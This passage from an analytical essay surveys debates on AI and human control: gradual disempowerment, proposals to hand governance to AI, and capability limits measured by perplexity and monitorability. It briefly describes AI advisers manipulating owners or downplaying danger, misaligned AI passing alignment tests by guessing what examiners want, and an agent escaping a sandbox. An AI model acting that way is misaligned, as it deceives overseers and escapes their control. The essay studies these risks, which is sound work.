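The oil states don't all support the theory equally well. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler each from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to what rulers think they must do to stay in power. So the incentives from resource wealth don't fully determine how rulers treat their people. But Omanis got good hospitals from a sultan they could not vote out, so Oman offers little reassurance about control. Norway is more encouraging. It has remained a democracy with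 an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, though it had built that democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho asks "who controls those who control the AI". He describes how competing governments might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, until those companies absorbed much of the energy and transport industries and became partners of the security services. Such a company could cut off a country's access to AI, with an effect like that of a general strike. Elites would then have less reason to keep public schools or support a basic income, because they would no longer need the people who benefit. He also fears that people would stop investing in skills, which would speed up their replacement. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for.

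None of these changes requires anyone to seize power, but AI could also help people who try. Forethought, a research organisation, has studied how a small group might use AI to seize power. Such a seizure and gradual disempowerment could reinforce each other. Drago and Laine think AI armies could make a coup easier, because far fewer people would have to go along with it, or harder, because programmers can make the machines obey limits that human soldiers might ignore. Drago and Laine leave the overall effect open.

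### Whether advisers would warn people in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its writer calls rough notes, is the fullest published criticism of the argument. It accepts that AI could concentrate power in few hands, but doubts that AI could disempower everybody unless it were misaligned. The writer asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would come to lose their power. If the technical problem of alignment were solved, these people could have truthful, superintelligent advisers who would warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to prevent it. They are also few enough to strike a bargain, especially since they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish cheating. The writer guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme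 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That guess has no calculation behind it, but the reasoning is good, and Kulveit and colleagues' claim is weakest for people at the very top and harder to rebut for everyone else. An honest adviser can tell a clerk that her profession is losing influence, but she may have no way to act on the warning. Her employer may know it too and automate anyway because a rival has. Whether firms face that pressure is a factual question with its own evidence.

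People may also choose advisers who don't warn them. In the same notes, the writer tries to make the best case for the other side and finds it more convincing than expected. The writer imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival parts of the world, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. People who hand more over to slightly misaligned AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter. They come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. Some people still buy truthful systems, but others take those systems' warnings as an insult. This is a real difficulty for an AI that respects its users' wishes, because some users don't want to be lectured.

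Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, raised another objection in reply to Christiano's essay. He argued that a halfway state, with AI good enough to trust and bad enough to erode control, wouldn't last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would at once use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar criticism and adds that millions of AI systems would be working on alignment throughout the decline. This is a serious problem for any scenario in which mild misalignment lasts for decades. It is a weaker objection to the tax office example, where the system has no fault for better alignment research to correct, and the trouble is that people no longer know enough to have a view.

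Suppose every person had an AI that faithfully represented them and that they could always correct. In the table, this is the row where everyone's leverage grows tenfold and their shares of influence stay the same, so it would at least prevent a decline. One participant in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks it would mostly solve the problem, but finds it hard to tell why the paper reaches a different conclusion. The reason may be a doubt that everyone would get such an AI even if it cost nothing extra to make, or a belief that people would lose influence even with it. The doubt seems well founded, since nobody today has a right to an AI that represents them, and the companies that run the systems decide how they behave. The belief is harder to defend without explaining how well-informed, well-represented people would end up with something none of them wanted, with arms races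 as the usual example.

### Whether ownership and votes still count

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes that people would still own property after AI took their jobs. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own. If they do earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may keep those wages low, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners would also still be the customers, so they could refuse to pay for a culture that harmed them. Competition doesn't obviously push anyone to let AI own property, because an owner can leave all the work to AI and keep the profits.

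This argument is a convincing answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. But it does almost nothing to show that most people would keep control, as acknowledged in the notes, because a small fraction of people own most of the capital. Someone who lives on wages has little reason to care whether a few shareholders are in control or nobody is. Taxes could spread the income more widely, but only if the government still answers to the people who want that.

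Even owners may have less control than their property suggests. Christiano imagines investors who try to change the world with their profits and whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Wiener made the same point with a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who must often have steered his duller master while appearing to obey, although the master could have asked another Roman for advice. A milder example is the English aristocracy, which owned most of the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution. Much of the new industrial wealth went to other people, and the aristocrats' share of power shrank while they kept their estates. They remained very comfortable for a long time, so the case is much better evidence that owners can lose relative influence than that they can be ruined.

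Voters could also lose influence without any change in the law. If AI writes the bills, administers the programmes and reports on how well they work, voters judge the government mainly on information from the government's own systems. They could use their own AI to check that information, but how much this would help depends on whether they can understand its output.

### Earlier machines, and the people who resist

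Earlier automation did not leave people powerless, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. Most displaced workers eventually found other work, often better paid, and the countries that industrialised first mostly became more democratic. Carvalho replies that industrial machines took over particular manual tasks, which let people move up to work that needed intelligence, but that AI competes for that work too and "there may be no more rungs left". Drago and Laine contrast AI with laptops, which made analysts more productive but couldn't replace them because a manager couldn't give a laptop a task in plain English.

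The history is also only partly reassuring. Carvalho points out that industrialisation destroyed older ways of life and brought the threat of revolution, and that governments built public schools, pensions and unemployment insurance partly to avert it. Ordinary people won those things when factories and armies needed them in very large numbers. So the past shows that people can turn a new technology to their advantage while they have labour or military service to withhold. Whether they will have that bargaining power this time depends on how much work AI leaves them, which isn't settled. Ball observes that jobs have held up better than many forecasters would have guessed, which is some evidence that people still have it.

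Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out people's reactions. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real societies have strikes, movements, counter-movements and governments that change course. People also react to forecasts. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could similarly provoke a political conflict long before AI could do so. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a social singularity, and thinks that the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as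 from the AI itself.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios read too smoothly, and that the future probably has more turning points than they allow. But some of this literature does include resistance. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, though he thought most would be badly aimed because people would have only a vague sense of what had gone wrong. He also thought some countries might slow AI substantially, and would then fall behind economically and militarily. Opposition also relies on people being needed, as workers are when they strike or soldiers when they mutiny, and AI may remove that need. Jedlička's point is therefore strongest for the next several years, when people still have most of their bargaining power, and weakens the longer they wait to use it.

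*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It would leave most of the work until the process has begun, because the process would be gradual, and by then people would understand it much better and could use powerful AI to respond. That makes sense if the early stages look like a problem, but in the tax office they look like an improvement, because the queues get shorter.

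In the same notes, the writer questions whether people are worse off when AI makes their decisions, as most of this argument assumes. The writer says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI that decided better might increase their effective control over what happens to them. On that view, insisting on human decisions could one day be like letting a ten-year-old make the big choices for a family.

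## The view that handing decisions over to AI can be right

Most patients would think it reckless to tell a surgeon where to cut. People hand over decisions like this when a mistake would be serious and someone else would decide better. Some people in AI expect the same reasoning to apply to machines. According to Mills, Amodei and others think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than people at curing disease or averting disasters.

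The argument can be made narrowly, for single tasks such as driving, where people can compare the machine's results with their own, or broadly, for the direction of a whole society. Someone can accept the narrow argument and reject the broad one, which Amodei says is roughly his position.

### Tasks where the machine has the better record

Defenders of the narrow argument usually point to self-driving cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has reported that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do. Suppose a driverless fleet would have 20 such crashes where human drivers would have 100. A city that insisted on a human driver in every car would then be accepting 80 more crashes that injure people.

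There is less evidence on deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet has to cover hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare its death rate precisely with that of human drivers. But fatal crashes and injury crashes have many of the same causes, so a car that avoids most injury crashes probably avoids many fatal ones too.

Giving a person the final say over an AI system can make the pair less accurate than the system alone. Suppose the system gets 95 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a person gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 times, and the system will be right in 19 of those cases. The pair will get 80 decisions right if the person always prevails and 95 if the system does. Overruling the system only in the four cases where the person is right would raise the score to 99,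 but someone who could reliably identify those cases would be a much better judge than the 80 suggests. This potential loss of accuracy is the best reason for people to give up the final say in a particular task, such as reading scans, checking for fraud or driving.

People can also reverse such a decision, as California did in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then paused its driverless rides nationwide, while Waymo's cars kept running.

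The state cared about how often the cars hurt people, but also about what a car did after a crash and whether the company was open about it, so crash rates alone would not have settled this case. The suspension may have led to more crashes, since some of the displaced passengers will have travelled with human drivers, who may crash more often. California could accept that risk because it had kept the legal power to withdraw permission from one company alone, and because the city still had plenty of people who knew how to drive.

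### Five versions of a general handover

The best-known defence of the broad argument is *Against Against Handover* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes two ideas that critics tend to conflate. "Successionism" holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. "Handoverism", which Alexander finds plausible, puts human interests first but holds that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best.

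He describes five versions, whose names mostly come from familiar political ideas. Read in that light, they leave people quite different things:

- **Kemalist AI.** The name recalls the Turkish army, which long regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed several elected governments. People would run their own politics until they broke some founding principle, when the AI would step in.
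- **President Claude.** An AI would run the government. People would keep whatever checks they now have on a president, such as elections, courts and a legislature, provided those still worked.
- **Parliament of Angels.** Many AI systems would deliberate and make the laws. People might still decide whom or what each one represented, but would not take part in the bargaining.
- **Night Watchman.** In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. People would decide everything outside that duty.
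- **God.** A single AI would choose the direction of the world, and people would live with what it chose.

How much control people would keep depends on how powerful the AI is as well as how often it uses that power. A night-watchman AI strong enough to stop every war would also be strong enough to do anything else, so people would be relying on its restraint. President Claude would interfere in daily life far more often, but voters might be able to remove it.

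Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the last version. He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". People could then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. The reasoning is hard to fault if one grants the premise. An AI that wanted what people want, and knew far better how to get it, would by definition do better without their instructions.

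Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in making the premise true, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is largely a plan for doing that. Its writers call it the least bad plan they know of, and they offer its detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argued for replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to solve alignment.

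Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover so far. In it, people have about ten years of real control over the pace of AI, with two governments strong enough to enforce it. After 2040, people's control would depend on what they had settled by then and on whether the superintelligence respected it.

Someone who accepts the narrow argument, and wants to hand over decisions purely to save lives, has good reason to wait ten years. During the delay, people would die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. About 60 million people die each year, so if an aligned superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting ten years would mean 60 million more deaths. That is about 0.7% of the people now alive, so if the delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by even one percentage point, it would save more lives than were lost by waiting.

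### The dispute of November and December 2026

These ideas became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's report. Her sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected remarks by Amodei. In February he spoke of turning life-critical cases over to AI and added that society would need time to adapt. The same month he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research teams and give orders to people, and sketched a possible economy in which AI distributed resources according to what it thought worth rewarding. An Anthropic slide that emerged in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

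Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, writing that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its reporting.

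The earlier remarks support only part of the label. Several concern particular fields, and the one about research teams is a prediction, which doesn't imply that the speaker welcomes the outcome. Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called Axios's framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses AI agents lets them make some decisions. He also doubted that the slide, which dates from 2023, had received full corporate approval. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks.

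The distinction between tasks and governance is clear for cars but much less clear for building AI. Amodei wrote that his company didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but he did not say where the line should be. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic states that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each version directly speeds up work on the next. Writing code is a task, but a system that decided what its successors would be like would have more influence over the future than most governments, even without formal authority.

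Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, also rejected the view that Ball had called the silent consensus. Williams was unconvinced by Amodei. He thought readers could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and said that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Such statements are decent evidence of Brown's views and of opinion within the company, but weak evidence of what Amodei privately believes, which outsiders have no good way to determine.

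Nobody has measured how common the view is. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of it, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. She was new to San Francisco at the time. Her figures also include people who are merely resigned to a handover, so they don't measure how many want one.

Her first objection is that its supporters have worked out so little. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a regime, how most of humanity would consent to it, or how people would remain useful to one another. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, she says it inverts Silicon Valley's founding myth because, for the first time, a technology's stated goal is to reduce human agency. That description fits the God version, but it fits self-driving cars poorly because they give blind passengers more freedom to travel.

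Someone can also deny intending to hand over control without explaining what would happen instead. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI #197* that "not the plan" isn't a plan, and says he knows of no stable alternative to handing over control once superintelligence exists.

### From one task to a whole society

Waymo's record is persuasive because of conditions that are easy to overlook. People broadly agree that a crash is bad. Waymo's cars make millions of trips, so faults show up in the figures or in the news. Millions of human drivers provide a comparison, and the passenger still chooses the destination.

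It is hard to tell whether an AI makes good decisions for a whole society, because there is no second copy of the society under human rule to compare, and its members disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose an AI system decides how much of a country's budget to spend on the old and how much on schools. Economists could measure life expectancy and exam results for decades without finding out whether the split was right, because that depends on what the young and the old owe each other.

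Supporters can reply that people could transfer decisions gradually, letting AI take over driving, then medical diagnosis, then the electricity grid, and requiring a good record each time. This is much more sensible than transferring everything at once, and it could work in many fields. But separate records don't cover the choices between fields. A system with an excellent record of treating patients and another with an excellent record of running the grid may both need the same money, and neither record shows which should get it. A society could have good evidence for every transfer and still end up handing over the choices between fields without any evidence about how well AI makes them.

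Alexander's argument avoids this problem because it relies on people knowing that the AI is aligned, not on a record in driving or medicine.

### How people could know

Anthropic trains its AI not to undermine human oversight, but its own safety researchers do not claim to have solved the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By Stanciuc's account, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

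How sure would people need to be? Suppose they value a future in which they stay in charge at 50, a good handover at 100 and a bad one at −1,000. If p is the probability that the AI is aligned, handing over is better only when

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 50

which requires p to be above about 95%. Now suppose they start out 80% sure, and the AI passes a test that every aligned AI would pass. If a misaligned AI would pass only 10% of the time, their confidence rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%, and they should go ahead. But if a misaligned AI could guess what the examiners wanted and pass 90% of the time, their confidence rises only to about 82%. A test that works well on a weak system can tell people almost nothing about a strong one, and a general handover would involve the strongest there is.

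Defenders of handing over can fairly answer that keeping humans in charge is dangerous too. If people expected human rule to end in a catastrophic war, and valued it at −500 instead of 50, the same calculation would favor handing over at about 45%. The debate therefore depends partly on how bad people expect human rule to be. The laboratory employee Teslo spoke to was more afraid that everyone might die than of a permanent AI ruler. But desperate people are poor judges of whether a rescuer is trustworthy, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to encourage their despair. The decade in *AI 2040* is valuable partly because it would let people decide in calmer conditions and with better tests.

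### Whose consent, and for how long

Alexander's condition is that people determine the AI's alignment to "our own satisfaction", which leaves open who "we" are. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that AI companies have already made that decision for everyone else. Anthropic and a nonprofit once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values, but the company could decide whether to use their answers. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into that document, though he said he wouldn't do it today because the legislative process is so slow. He was discussing a company document, not a country's government, but the remark seems to conflict with his later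 statement that society should never sacrifice legitimacy to efficiency.

Even a fair worldwide vote would bind people who had no say in it. Suppose that in 2040 70% of adults vote for the God version. By 2120 nearly all of them are dead, and nearly everyone alive has grown up under an arrangement they never chose and can't end. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine denied that any generation may bind its successors and called the attempt "governing beyond the grave". John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. People who voted for permanent AI rule would be giving away not only their own freedom but also that of people not yet born.

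A permanent handover of power to AI would take the choice away from later generations, whereas a generation that waits leaves its descendants free to hand over power themselves. The usual reply is that every generation inherits institutions it didn't choose, as Americans born this year will inherit a constitution written in the eighteenth century. Refusing a handover would also be a choice made for descendants, who might inherit wars and diseases that AI could have prevented. Both points are true, but later generations can amend a constitution or reverse a refusal, and they could not undo a permanent handover.

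The AI could also promise to give power back whenever a majority asked. That would answer most of Paine's objection and make the God version more like President Claude. The value of that promise would depend on whether the AI kept it and whether people in 2120 still knew enough to run things.

### Living under a benevolent master

Parekh reports that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the closest picture of a good future. In those books, enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation. Its people live long, mostly pleasant lives, and nobody starves or has to work. If such a society went well for everyone in it, it is hard to see what a citizen could complain about.

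In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination. The more common view is that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may spend every day as he likes, but only because the master allows it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything. The law and custom of the time would have let him forbid it all, so Nora depends on his goodwill.

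Under the God version, everyone would be in Nora's position. The AI might never refuse a reasonable request, but people would have no way to make it agree. On Pettit's theory, a powerful institution doesn't dominate people if they can force it to serve their interests, for instance through elections and courts. That is why it matters so much whether anyone could remove President Claude. Riding in a Waymo is harmless on this account because a regulator can order such cars off the road, as California did with Cruise's.

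One reply is that an aligned AI would follow people's interests more faithfully than any elected government does. But it would do so because of its character, without anyone forcing it to, and people disagree deeply about whether this matters. Someone who cares only about how lives go will see no loss, while someone who thinks adults are entitled to a say in their own affairs will see a large one, however well the AI behaves. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a smaller example of a friend who had never played Pokémon Blue for speed, but who had a world record in the computer-assisted version after a couple of days of giving Claude instructions. It is not obvious how much of that achievement was his.

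In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher raises a related worry about government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy". He starts from an older argument for rule by experts: if some decisions are better than others, and one group is best at finding the good ones, that group should decide. The argument looks stronger when algorithms replace the experts, since algorithms can be much better at finding good decisions. Danaher objects that people are entitled to take part in public decisions and to understand the reasons for them, at least in outline. David Estlund made a similar point against rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

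Danaher distinguishes decisions that officials keep secret from decisions whose reasoning is too complex for people to follow. A court can order a government to publish a secret, but it can't make citizens understand a million interacting variables. He considers several remedies, including improving human abilities and pairing people with algorithms of their own, and is pessimistic about them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years all humans "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

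Danaher's worry is about decisions whose reasoning no human critic can follow. Central banks don't already pose this problem, even though most people have no idea how they set interest rates. Some people do know, and they disagree in public. A voter can choose which of them to believe, and a new government can appoint different ones.

Life under a benevolent AI might still be better than war or early death. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept an AI's rule if it could cure her. But an AI could also cure her without having power over her, as doctors do, so the promise of better medicine is a weak reason to hand over decisions in general. The need for protection is harder for critics to answer. If any company or government could build a hostile superintelligence, stopping all of them might require an AI that no one could overrule, unless people could agree not to build such systems.

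## The view that control lasts only if AI's capability is limited

Some people who fear an AI that no one could overrule conclude that developers should stop before building one. Like Ball, they want people to stay in charge, but they doubt that good intentions, in people or in the AI, would be enough. They think that once AI is far more capable than people, nobody could control even a well-intentioned system, because nobody could judge its proposals.

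OpenAI now accepts a cautious form of this argument. In the statement of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that good alignment might not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is more certain in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he calls superintelligence "inherently uncontrollable" and says that many of its dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

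### Whether control requires understanding

Suppose a town council wants to protect either the old town or the farmland from floods, and nobody knows beforehand which it will prefer. An AI draws up a plan for each and will carry out whichever the council picks. If the council's engineers can tell which plan is which 90% of the time, the outcome carries about 0.53 bits of information about what the council wanted. If the plans become so complicated that the engineers are right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 0.03 bits. Although this AI obeys every order, that is as low as the figure for machine B, which ignored its operator 40% of the time.

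The council could ask the AI which plan protects the old town. If the AI answered honestly, the council would regain its full bit of control without understanding either plan. People control many things this way. Someone who can't play chess can tell a chess program to win or lose, and get that result without understanding its moves. So people don't need to understand the means to have control, as long as they can reliably influence the ends.

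But people also need some way to find out whether their influence is reliable. Anyone can see who won a chess game, and the council will learn something from the next flood. With a whole country's schools, courts or budget, people might never agree on whether the results were good. The ends are also less separate from the means than they seem. A vast plan has thousands of side effects, and the AI has to choose which to mention. What the council wants will depend partly on that choice, even if everything the AI tells it is true.

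The argument is therefore weaker than Aguirre's wording suggests, but still serious. If the capability gap grew large, people might still get what they wanted, but they would be relying on the AI's own reports to know that and might not notice if they stopped getting it. They could still set goals, but they would lose most of their knowledge of what the system was doing. Anyone who agrees with Pettit about benevolent masters would already consider that too great a loss.

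The gap in capability between AI and people also matters more in some subjects than in others. A simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof that no person could have found, but there is no such check for whether a new constitution is wise. Researchers have run experiments on how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the answer probably differs by field. If so, a single limit on capability would be stricter than necessary for mathematics and perhaps too lax for politics.

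### Barring a combination of abilities

Aguirre would leave most AI alone, but he wants governments to forbid systems that match or exceed the best people in autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can take on) and intelligence (how well they do them). He thinks a system that strong in all three respects could replace people altogether. He thinks people can manage systems that are strong in one respect and, with much more care, those that are strong in two. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, plays Go extremely well but does nothing else.

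He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he says that human control of them would require people to make the important decisions themselves. Wherever a system acted alone, its developers would have to estimate the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. Ideally the justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. When Aguirre was writing, programmers could prove only simple properties of short programs. AI has since become far better at proofs, so this hope looks more realistic now. But a proof needs an exact statement of the claim, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one for "people still make the important decisions".

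Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to limit. Aguirre's line permits a general and highly intelligent system that only answers questions, but a programmer can turn that system into an agent with a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out the step, reports the result and repeats. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that people were still closely involved in what most AI systems did. Eighteen months later Groth was reading a morning digest of his agents' work, and those agents were far from superintelligent. People can hand over decisions to quite modest systems, so limiting capability would not be enough without Aguirre's rule about who makes the important decisions.

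Aguirre admits that the ban would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that biologists and chemists with excellent tools would get most of the benefits anyway. He adds that people can still build superintelligence later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not get a second attempt if they rush. He doesn't rule it out for ever, but wants humanity as a whole to decide deliberately whether to build it.

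In 2026 Claude, a general model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against the idea that narrow tools can deliver nearly everything people want. But mathematicians can check a proof without giving the system that found it any power to act, so a ban on full autonomy might not slow mathematics much. It would cause longer delays in fields such as drug development, where a system that ran its own experiments day and night could save years.

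### Limits relative to people

OpenAI proposes two principles instead of a ban. First, AI developers should agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. It has held back at least once, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

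How strict the limit is depends on who counts as "people". It might rise slowly or not at all if AI is compared with an unaided person, but if the person can use the latest AI, the limit would rise whenever AI improved and would hardly restrain anyone. A real duty to prove safeguards could stop a company for years, so the education researcher Stephen Downes seems too harsh when he calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI named no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

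To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The score depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂, … it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, so it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of ½ would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

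OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). If his logarithms are natural, as is usual in machine learning, the scores convert as follows.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
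| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These small differences multiply with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the mathematical model gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

### Whether perplexity can measure the gap

Perplexity is useful as a shared measure because it is a single number that developers already calculate. It also tracks progress that a count of computing power would miss, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it a natural metric for setting limits. Mowshowitz agrees that it is useful but describes two large problems with it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his weblog Don't Worry About the Vase.

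One problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, but the models became much more capable, mostly because the company trained them further after pretraining and taught them to reason at length before answering. A limit on perplexity set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. The other problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same as 0.76 at another. OpenAI's figures also come from its private source code, and *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders can't use that code to check them.

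A more basic problem with using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" is that people are bad at next-token prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, and people did worse than even fairly small models. On this scale AI overtook people years before it could do most of their work, so a person's score is useless as a starting point for measuring the gap. People also can't tell from a model's score what it will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

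Perplexity can therefore show that AI is improving quickly, but not whether people can still control it. OpenAI's other measure, monitorability, comes closer to showing this. It is whether developers can still reliably track what a model is doing, and the company wants the first threshold to depend on it. Developers might then use perplexity to decide when to check a model and monitorability to decide whether to continue. This would help greatly against a deceptive AI but less with the town council's problem, because an engineer could read all of an honest AI's reasoning, find no deceit and still not know whether the plan was good.

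### Not building superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the dangers of advanced AI long before the current companies existed, oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), they say they expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. Their reasoning differs from the capability-gap argument. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue its own goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive the mistake. They don't expect anyone to face the milder problem of an AI that means well but is too clever to supervise.

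They also give a reason to doubt that thresholds would work. AI progress doesn't stop at the human level and may pass it quickly. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If general ability rose as quickly, a company that planned to test its safeguards at each step might pass several steps between tests.

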